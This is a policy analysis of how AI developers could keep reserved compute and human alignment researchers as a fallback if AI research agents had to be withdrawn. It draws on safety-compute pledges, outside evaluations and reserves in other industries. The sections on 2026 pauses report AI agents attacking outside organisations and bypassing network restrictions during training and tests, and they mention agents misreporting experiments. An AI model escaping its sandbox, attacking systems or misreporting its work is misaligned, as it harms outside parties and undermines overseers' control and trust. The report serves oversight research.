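However, the pledge's purpose broadened between the announcement and the letter. In 2023 OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "AI safety" could also include work such as stopping a current chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. This work is useful, but OpenAI would have had to do much of it anyway to sell its products.

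OpenAI could still literally keep its promise. The four years end in July 2027, and if capacity has tripled every year, OpenAI could supply all 20 units in the last year with 0.7% of that year's compute. But this would not help the projects that the Superalignment team could not run in 2023 and 2024. Late compute would be just as useless to a fallback team that needed it during a withdrawal.

### Would a fallback have fared better?

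The reserve in the worked case costs about 1.7% of the research budget before lending, which is far easier to spare than the 20% of all compute promised to the Superalignment team. Managers would also have less reason to resent the reserve, because they could lend the chips to other teams in ordinary years.

A fallback's chips would also be easier to take. When OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests, about 25 people knew that their experiments had not run, and one of their leaders eventually told the public. If managers took chips from a fallback in an ordinary year, no experiment would stop, and people might not discover the loss until a drill or a withdrawal.

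The complaint about old chips also applies to a fallback. A company could keep its reserve at 100 million accelerator-hours but move it to older hardware each time it bought new chips. If an old chip did a third as much work per hour as a new one, the reserve would equal about 33 million hours on new chips.

This evidence comes from one broken or unfinished promise at one company, made before AI agents could do much research. A developer can announce a large amount of safety compute and leave the intended team short of it within a year, but we can't infer from one case how often that happens.

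### How much compute does Anthropic give to safety?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures describe actual use rather than a promise, but they cover only about a week.

Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with OpenAI's 20%, because OpenAI's pledge referred to all its compute and Anthropic's figure covers only research and development. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute went to research, as its accounts for the first half of the year suggest, safety work took roughly 4% of the total. That is at least twice the share OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, but it covers safety work across the whole company rather than by one team.

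A single week's figures also can't show whether a company is keeping up its spending on safety. The safety percentage can change because other research uses more or less compute. If safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and a large training run then ends, reducing the total to 75, the safety share rises to 8% without any extra safety research. Regular figures, in accelerator-hours as well as percentages, would make a real cut much easier to spot.

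Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at 6%, so a lower figure next year would not break a commitment. It also expects its measurements to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

### The check that METR did not make

An outside review of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much compute the company allocates to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway. The review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the earlier estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far. They do not explain who removed the compute check or why.

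The check may be missing simply because METR already had the difficult job of measuring how much AI was speeding up research, and because safety compute is hard to define. For example, an experiment that trains a model to stop cheating on coding tasks makes the model both safer and more useful to customers. Without the check, Anthropic is the only source for the 6% figure, though that isn't evidence that the company exaggerated it.

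According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and let it interview about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases where it considered the material too sensitive. An evaluator with that much access could probably also check what share of its resources a company sets aside for safety, if the company agreed on what to count.

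METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no significant bottleneck, in compute for experiments or elsewhere, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

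The share of resources spent on safety matters more when models improve faster. If models improve as much in about six months as they used to in a year, safety researchers have half as long to study each step. To do the same amount of work on each one, they would need to work twice as fast or have about twice the resources. A company could therefore keep its safety share steady and still do less safety work on each step.

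Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat published, he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to hide a training method but a much weaker one to hide how much compute goes to safety, since learning that the share was 6% rather than 4% would not help a rival build a better model.

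Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and monitor measures including compute allocation. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this plan.

### What happened when developers stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work for safety reasons in 2026, which is evidence that competition doesn't always win.

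In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to training aimed at deploying its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

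Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. The company then stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes. After ending that run, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

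OpenAI's count of 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday dates from November. This suggests that at least part of the pause had ended by then, unless the figure described an earlier period or staff were using less capable models.

These pauses show that a developer can stop important work at short notice and accept some delay. They are much weaker evidence that it could continue alignment research without its main agents. When OpenAI stopped training certain models in August, its alignment researchers did not have to give up the agents they already used.

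The September pause was closer to a withdrawal. "Inference with tool-use" means running a model that can act through software, which is how research agents work. If the pause covered the agents that OpenAI's alignment researchers normally used, those researchers had to do without them or use older models. OpenAI could get a rough estimate of coverage, without a special trial, by comparing what the researchers finished during the pause with what they had finished in the weeks before. However, any researchers investigating the incident would have finished less of their normal work anyway.

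### Could a pause replace reserved compute?

Pausing research can also free many chips. At the rate implied by Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, research compute costs about $26 billion a year, or $500 million a week. Stopping half of that research for one week would free $250 million worth of compute, as much as the worked case reserves for a year.

A developer that was certain to pause its other research after a withdrawal would need little reserved compute and could spend more of its fallback budget on researchers and a parallel AI system. This is a serious argument against setting aside a large block of chips in advance.

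But a developer can't be certain it will pause. The pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which agents reached or attacked systems outside the company. A withdrawal might begin with a dozen misreported experiments that no outsider knows about, and managers could more easily argue that the evidence was too weak to justify stopping. The investigation may also take months, and a pause becomes harder to sustain as rivals release new models. Reserved compute would let alignment researchers keep working after the rest of the company resumed training.

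A pause can also free up engineers whose training runs have stopped. They might help rebuild tools, rerun experiments or read transcripts, but many would know little about alignment research, and some would be out of practice at working without agents.

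## What has happened to standby capacity in other industries?

AI developers have not been handing off research for long enough to show how a reserve holds up over a decade. Governments, electricity companies and banks have kept reserves for much longer. Their published record probably makes reserves look worse than they are, because investigators rarely write long reports about one that worked.

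### California's mobile hospitals and ventilators

In 2006, when people feared that avian flu would become a pandemic, California paid for three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each. The state budgeted $18.3 million for them, according to the California Department of Finance's *California State Budget 2006-07* (2006). It set aside another $195.8 million for preparations that included 2,400 ventilators, more than 50 million masks and 3.7 million courses of antiviral drugs.

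ABC7 News reports that storing and maintaining the hospitals cost $1.7 million a year, and the other supplies cost $4.1 million. The governor and legislature could cut either sum in any annual budget. In 2011 the state had a $26 billion deficit, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and the governor's budget removed the funding for the hospitals' upkeep.

The $1.727 million cut closed less than 0.01% of the deficit, but it was large for the agency that ran the hospitals. The State of California's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011) shows that it equalled about 60% of what the agency's own operations had received from the state's General Fund the year before. The agency would have had few other items of that size to cut.

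Politicians knew the risk of cutting the hospitals' funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) reported that legislators from both parties had agreed to the cut, and warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster. The senator who chaired the budget subcommittee told ABC7 News that people could die in a large earthquake without the hospitals, but he did not expect the legislature to find the money.

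The hospitals then became less ready in stages. Their manufacturer waived a $1 million annual fee in return for permission to lease two of the three to other governments. Officials considered allowing up to seven days to set them up instead of three, or shipping them to Haiti (California Healthline, *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*). By 2013 the agency had removed the only one in Southern California to save money (Idyllwild Town Crier, 2013). A funding bill passed the State Assembly 80 to 0 in 2016 but died in a Senate committee (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History*, 2016).

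When covid arrived in 2020, California had already given most of the supplies to local hospitals. Nobody had maintained them, and the masks had expired, as had all 21 million masks in the state's emergency stockpile, CalMatters (2020) reported. That March, the state added $10.6 million to the agency's budget to buy and refurbish ventilators, buy infusion pumps and transport patients, according to a letter from the Joint Legislative Budget Committee (2020).

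Abandoning the upkeep may have been a reasonable choice for this emergency. At $5.8 million a year, the state would have saved about $52 million over nine years. In April 2020 it could spare 500 ventilators for other states (Chen, 2020, *Controversy in California after governor sends 500 ventilators back to national stockpile*). California also spent nearly $200 million on temporary care sites that gave little help, because existing hospitals expanded their capacity more than planners expected (Thompson, *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals*). Another 600 beds might have made little difference. The masks are a clearer loss, since hospitals had to ration them. No large earthquake has yet tested the decision to neglect the mobile hospitals.

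### Standby vaccine plants

In the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccines were not widely available in the United States until the virus had already spread. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded in 2012 by funding three standby plants. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Texas A&M University ran one in Texas, and the company now called CSL Seqirus ran one in North Carolina. In a flu pandemic, the programme was meant to produce at least 50 million finished doses within four months.

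The government spent about $400 million on building and equipping the three plants and training workers, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. Keeping each plant ready would have cost another $30–60 million a year. Before covid, BARDA, the HHS agency in charge, spent an average of only $4 million a year on orders from the plants, about 2–4% of the cost of keeping all three ready.

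Comparing these plants with California's supplies suggests that upkeep costs more when a reserve depends on people staying in practice.

| Reserve | Cost to buy or build | Yearly upkeep | Upkeep as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's stored supplies | About $148m | $4.1m | 3% |
| California's mobile hospitals | $18.3m | $1.7m | 9% |
| One vaccine plant, on average | About $200m | $30–60m | 15–30% |

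The figure for the plants includes the operators' own contributions but leaves out earlier spending on the North Carolina site.

BARDA tried to get money for upkeep, but HHS did not include it in its budgets for 2018 to 2020. BARDA also avoided formally declaring the reserve plants ready to provide their regular services, because it would then have owed them fees it could not pay.

HHS had expected the three plants to stay in practice by making drugs and vaccines for other companies. But few companies used them, because they worried that the government would displace their work in an emergency. A 2018 government review found that two of the plants were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Teams at an AI developer might be equally wary of building a project on chips that could be reclaimed for the fallback, which would make lending out the chips less valuable.

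GAO distinguishes a plant's capacity, meaning its buildings and equipment, from its capability, which includes skilled workers and reliable quality control. In 2020 and 2021 the government spent more than $750 million to reserve the two plants still in the programme. The plants had the capacity but had to hire staff and set up quality systems during the pandemic.

Emergent stopped production from April to July 2021 after reporting cross-contamination, and its agreement with BARDA ended that November. The company discarded ingredients for about 400 million vaccine doses, according to a congressional investigation that ABC News covered. None of the plants produced vaccine reliably enough to meet the programme's goal.

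GAO's explanation that the plants failed because they had too little work comes largely from BARDA and the operators. Both would rather blame a lack of money than their own performance. The congressional investigators found that Emergent's plant had problems before it won its 2020 contract, so poor management may also have contributed. Regular production would at least have given BARDA a chance to find those problems before it needed the plant.

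### Paying power plants to be available

Demand for electricity peaks on a few very hot or very cold days, and some power plants rarely run on any others. Suppose one of these plants costs $80,000 a year per megawatt to keep open, burns $100 of fuel for each megawatt-hour it produces, and runs for 50 hours a year. To break even on energy sales alone, its owner has to sell at an average of $1,700 per megawatt-hour. If regulators cap the price at $1,000, the owner earns at most $45,000 a year per megawatt after paying for fuel, and so loses at least $35,000 per megawatt. The owner would close the plant, even though people would need it on the days when demand is highest.

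A capacity market pays the owner of a standby power plant to keep it open. The grid operator forecasts the highest demand, adds a safety margin and holds an auction in which plant owners offer to be available. An owner could offer his plant for $35,000 per megawatt a year. If the operator accepts, the owner receives at least that much whether or not the plant runs, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

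PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., uses such a market. After a severe cold spell in 2014, it introduced tougher rules that make generators pay penalties if they fail to deliver in an emergency. PJM first applied those rules on a wide scale during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, according to the American Public Power Association.

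On 24 December, unplanned outages took 47,000 megawatts out of service, almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity. Gas plants accounted for about 70% of the loss, mostly because equipment failed, probably in the extreme cold. According to Utility Dive, PJM called the scale of the outages "unprecedented and not anticipated". A reserve of hundreds of plants is less diverse than it looks if one cold night can disable many of them. Similarly, an older AI model kept as a fallback may share the flaw that made its successor untrustworthy.

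*Winter Storm Elliott* (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by PJM's own managers, reports that the grid operated reliably throughout the storm and exported power to neighbouring regions for part of it. PJM's customers had paid for enough plants that the grid could lose a quarter of them and keep running.

Generators that failed when they were most needed faced penalties of about $1.8 billion, or 45% of the nearly $4 billion that all generators earned for capacity that year. The roughly 750 plants and other resources that owed penalties stood to lose 83% of their own capacity payments.

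Severe storms are rare, so even a penalty of that size may be a weak incentive. Suppose the owner in the example earns $35,000 per megawatt a year and loses 83% of it whenever his plant fails in a severe storm. Suppose also that he expects such a storm every nine years, roughly the time between the 2014 cold spell and Elliott. His expected penalty is about $3,200 a year. If protecting the plant from the cold costs $5,000 a year, the penalty alone does not justify the expense.

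Penalties can also encourage the wrong behaviour. PJM (2023) acknowledged that its charges and bonuses sometimes conflicted with generators' incentives to follow its instructions. Many owners challenged their charges, and the federal energy regulator eventually approved a settlement of all the complaints (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Info*). PJM's review made 30 recommendations. Before the next winter, PJM had improved how generators report their condition and how it schedules them (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations*, 2024).

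### Liquid assets at banks

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it can fail within days if too many of them want it back. The liquidity coverage ratio makes large banks keep a reserve for this:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets / net cash outflow in a 30-day crisis

Liquid assets are cash and securities that the bank can sell quickly. Under the full rule, the ratio has to be at least 100%.

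Suppose, for illustration, that a bank holds $60 billion in insured deposits and $40 billion in uninsured ones, and that customers would withdraw 5% of the insured money and 40% of the uninsured money in a month-long crisis, or $19 billion altogether. The bank expects to collect $4 billion from borrowers that month, so its net outflow is $15 billion. Its $12 billion in liquid assets covers 80% of that, and it has to find another $3 billion to reach 100%.

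Some smaller banks are subject to a reduced rule that multiplies the outflow by 70%. Under that rule, this bank's outflow would count as $10.5 billion and its ratio would be 114%, so it would pass without holding any more liquid assets.

The reserve costs the bank the income it gives up by holding liquid assets instead of making loans. If liquid assets earn one percentage point less than loans, the extra $3 billion costs $30 million a year. The bank cannot legally cut the reserve, but Congress and regulators can change the law.

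Congress and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, loosened bank standards a decade after the financial crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve exempted the lowest category of these banks from the liquidity coverage ratio unless they relied heavily on short-term wholesale funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

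Silicon Valley Bank was in that category when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's mismanagement first, but it also blamed weaknesses in regulation and its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough.

Without the changes of 2018 and 2019, SVB would have been subject to the full ratio and would have fallen short of it. The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB's ratio was about 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. The Yale Program on Financial Stability used public accounts and estimated a ratio of 75% for the end of 2022, a shortfall of $18 billion, according to Finadium. SVB would have met the reduced requirement in every month of its last year, with ratios of 102–103%. The 70% multiplier alone would imply higher ratios than these, so other parts of the calculation presumably differ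 too.

Whether the full rule would have saved the bank is disputed. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the 2018 law "had nothing to do with the failure of SVB". In his view, supervisors did not need another ratio, because the bank's ordinary regulatory reports already showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices and that uninsured depositors might run.

The size of the run supports part of his argument. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, and an extra $14 billion in liquid assets would not have covered that. SVB was also failing its own liquidity stress test, which the looser rules still required. Supervisors tolerated that failure, so they might have tolerated a low ratio as well.

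But besides adding $14 billion, the full rule would have required SVB to publish its ratio every quarter, run its stress test monthly instead of quarterly, and periodically practise turning its assets into cash. SVB might then have changed its business much earlier, when it had more time. The full rule probably could not have stopped the run once it began, but it could have made the run less likely.

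### Conditions that mattered

California's hospitals and the vaccine plants had no dedicated payer, so their upkeep had to compete each year with spending that helped people immediately. PJM's capacity payments come from electricity bills, so no legislator can move the money to schools or clinics. Banks pay for their own liquidity, which secures the money but gives them a reason to lobby for a weaker rule.

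Regulators can enforce a promise of reserve capacity more easily if they can count what was promised. PJM, a grid operator, can compare the megawatts a plant promised with the megawatts it delivered each hour. Counting is less useful when the number is a poor guide to whether the reserve will work. California had bought 50 million masks, and a count would not have shown that they had expired.

A reserve also needs tests under near-real conditions. Before 2020, the vaccine plants had made only small batches of ingredients, and BARDA officials found that this experience did not necessarily prepare them to produce for a whole country. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its fallback team repeated one small experiment each quarter and the developer concluded that the team could run a research programme. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Barr* (2023) reported that, after SVB's collapse,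 the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr pointed to the speed of the run and to doubts about whether banks could turn their liquid assets into cash, and said liquidity rules might need another look.

Tests achieve little if nothing happens when an organisation fails them. SVB's supervisors knew the bank had failed a stress test but did not force it to fix the problem in time. PJM had real penalties, but a plant owner who thinks storms are rare may prefer to risk paying them. Smaller penalties for failing frequent, unannounced tests could work better than one large penalty every nine years, because the owner would expect to be caught.

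A fallback also has to keep its support through years when nobody needs it. California stopped paying for its hospitals five years after buying them, and Congress loosened the liquidity rules four years after regulators wrote the ratio into US law in 2014. Two cases are too few to show how long a fallback typically lasts, but they are consistent with budget pressure weakening it over time. PJM, by contrast, tightened its rules after the 2014 cold spell. This may have been easier because people see why they pay for spare plants whenever there is a bad winter, and because everyone notices a blackout. California still hasn't decided how much preparedness to pay for. It built a new stockpile, and officials were watching its cost closely even as they drew on it for bird flu, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*.

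### Where the comparison with alignment research fails

Meters record a power plant's output and markets price a bank's securities every day, but research ability has no comparable measure. Two teams of 150 people with the same chips could differ enormously in what they discovered after the AI researchers were withdrawn.

The vaccine plants are the closest match to a fallback alignment team, though their capability is easier to judge. BARDA officials said it was difficult to assess a plant's capability unless it was making a product, but a vaccine has a known recipe, and inspectors can check each batch against a standard. An alignment team would face a problem that nobody had solved. A drill could show that the team can train models and repeat known results without its usual agents. Planting a flaw for the team to find would be a harder test, but it would only cover flaws that people had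 already thought of.

Research ability can also become obsolete much faster. A gas plant that worked last winter can usually produce as much power next winter, and a mask lasts for years. In the six months to August 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. A fallback team that passed a drill in February might not have understood the company's tools and code by August, even if it had kept all its staff and funding.

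New technology can make a physical reserve obsolete too. HHS planned its vaccine plants around flu, but in 2020 it needed vaccines against a different virus, some made with methods no licensed vaccine had used before. One plant's representative told GAO that switching quickly from one production method to another is not easy. But vaccine technology changed over years, which gave planners more warning than a developer might get between two generations of agents.

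PJM and SVB also had no choice about when their emergencies began, whereas a developer decides whether its evidence against its agents is strong enough to withdraw them. If it suspects that its fallback is weak, it can avoid finding out by continuing to trust the agents. A grid operator short of power can often import some from its neighbours, and a bank short of cash can borrow from the central bank. A developer short of fallback capacity could perhaps rent more chips, but it would struggle to borrow researchers who already know its code.

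## Could voluntary commitments protect it?

The grid operator PJM can charge a power plant that fails in a storm, but an AI developer keeps a fallback by choice and can reverse that choice at the next budget review. To protect the fallback without a law, the developer would have to make a promise to keep it, and breaking that promise would have to cost more than keeping the fallback.

### What makes a promise costly to break

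A voluntary commitment needs a defined quantity, a baseline for measuring it, a date, a check by someone outside the company, and a consequence for failure. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge had a quantity and an end date, but its baseline soon went out of date, and OpenAI named no outside checker or penalty.

A developer like the one in the worked case could pledge the following:

1. From April 2027 to March 2030, the company will reserve at least 1.7% of the accelerator-hours it used for research in the previous quarter. An hour on an older chip will count only in proportion to the work it can do.
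2. At least 3% of its staff will be alignment researchers who spend two-thirds of their time working without AI agents. It will also keep one older model ready to run experiments in its current codebase.
3. Twice a year, on dates that an outside evaluator chooses and does not announce, the company will free the reserved chips within 24 hours and do alignment research for a week without its main agents.
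4. The evaluator will publish the results within 30 days, without needing the company's approval.
5. If the company misses a target or fails a drill, it will start no new frontier training run until it passes another drill.
6. The company will give 12 months' public notice before weakening any of these terms.

At Anthropic's September headcount, 3% of staff would be about 160 people.

| If the pledge omitted | The company could |
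|---|---|
| The link to the previous quarter's research | Keep the reserve at its original size, so that it fell to about 0.06% of research compute after three years of tripling |
| The adjustment for older chips | Fill the reserve with chips that do a third as much work |
| The quarterly requirement | Supply nothing until the last year |
| The hours without AI agents | Count researchers who have forgotten how to work without them |
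| The surprise dates | Reclaim the chips just before each drill and lend them out again afterwards |
| The evaluator's right to publish | Hide a failed drill until after a product release |
| The stop on new training runs | Admit the failure and carry on |
| The notice period | Cancel the pledge when it became inconvenient |

A determined company could still evade these terms. It might count product work as alignment research, or start a training run early because it expected to fail the next drill. The evaluator would need authority to settle disputes over such cases.

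The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how easily the evaluator can detect it. A company that secretly dropped the fallback in the worked case would save $225 million a year. If two surprise drills a year each had a 50% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure within the year would be 75%, and a penalty above $300 million would remove the expected gain. If outsiders had only a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $2.25 billion.

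A penalty that idled half of Anthropic's research chips would cost it about $250 million a week, and would have to last just over a week in the first case and nine weeks in the second. Both figures leave out any extra profit from beating a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a commitment with a much harsher consequence. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

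Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

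That argument is much stronger against a pause than against a fallback. A developer could lose its whole lead during a long pause, whereas the fallback in the worked case costs 1.5% of the research budget and lets the rest of the research continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI's initial reaction was also "rather negative".

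Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and it did have the right to revise it. But a promise that people rely on does more damage when it turns out to have an unstated condition. A developer that would keep a fallback only while its rivals did the same should say so from the start.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Some of these goals are specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run since April. The company graded its own work,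 but the goal had a baseline and a deadline, and a goal for keeping a fallback could have both too.

### What the latest version promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, commits the company to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic would consider a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

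If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

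Neither covers the most likely case, a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic may already have reached the capability threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports a claim that the company changed its prospectus from "may imminently meet" to "has met". This is weak evidence, because the article is AI-written and takes the claim from another organisation. If the claim is right, whether Anthropic has promised to delay now depends mainly on the state of the competition.

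Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. So a rival that built a fallback and published good drill results might push Anthropic to build one too.

But version 3.4 sets no minimum amount of compute or number of researchers for safety work. One executive, the responsible scaling officer, oversees the allocation of "sufficient resources". That officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a change until the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February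 and July 2026. Many of the recent changes were clarifications, but the company could remove a fallback pledge just as quickly.

### How three developers treat careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leave the companies room to respond to less careful competitors.

| Developer | When the clause matters | What the developer can do |
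|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A close rival lacks strong safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell whether it has them | Continue without a duty to delay. The board and the trust must approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision |
| OpenAI | OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | Relax its own safeguards, if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
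| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to follow some of its own protocols |

OpenAI's wording would protect a fallback better than Anthropic's, because developers can rarely see what happens inside each other's companies. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead of them.

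A voluntary commitment would not protect a fallback very well. If a rival had no fallback, and OpenAI judged that cutting its own added no meaningful risk, OpenAI could cut it to a handful of people and still be more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, because it requires neither proof nor an announcement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may change.

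### When would rivals keep a conditional promise?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other to cooperate, they all gain a lot if they do, a developer that cooperates alone loses little, one that exploits its rivals' cooperation gains little, and everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

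In the earlier contest between two developers, cutting a 2% fallback gained a developer about $0.2 billion overall, whatever its rival did. Each developer would therefore have a reason to cut even if it trusted the other to keep its fallback. A voluntary commitment would have to change the consequences of cutting to protect the fallback.

Suppose the same contest can repeat each year, and each developer keeps its fallback only as long as the other does. A developer that cuts its fallback gains $0.2 billion that year but loses $0.3 billion in each later contest, because its rival has cut too. Keeping the fallback pays if the chance of another contest after each one is above about 41%. If a cut stays secret for three years, the chance has to be above 74%.

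Quick detection therefore makes cooperation much easier. Cooperation is harder when developers believe the race is nearly over, because a developer that expects to win permanently next year has little reason to fear how its rival will respond the year after.

Rivals could also avoid the risk of acting alone by signing a pledge that takes effect only once enough of them have joined. If every developer had to sign, any one of them could block it. It might work better for the pledge to take effect once the signatories together control, say, 80% of the compute used for frontier research.

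A developer could instead keep a small fallback unconditionally and promise to enlarge it when others follow. In the earlier contest, a fallback of up to about 1.2% of research effort was worth keeping even if the rival had none. A developer might keep 1% regardless and raise it to 2% once an evaluator confirmed that a named rival had done the same. This works only if a 1% fallback is large enough to be useful.

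### From an open letter to embedded evaluators

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

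The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies recognise the problem, but it did not commit their employers to anything. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that this would require agreed thresholds, a body with the standing to call a pause, and a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, none of which existed.

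In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

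In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. An evaluator working on those terms could check compliance with most of the sample pledge.

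OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

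For example, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list, according to Head Topics' copy of the story. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

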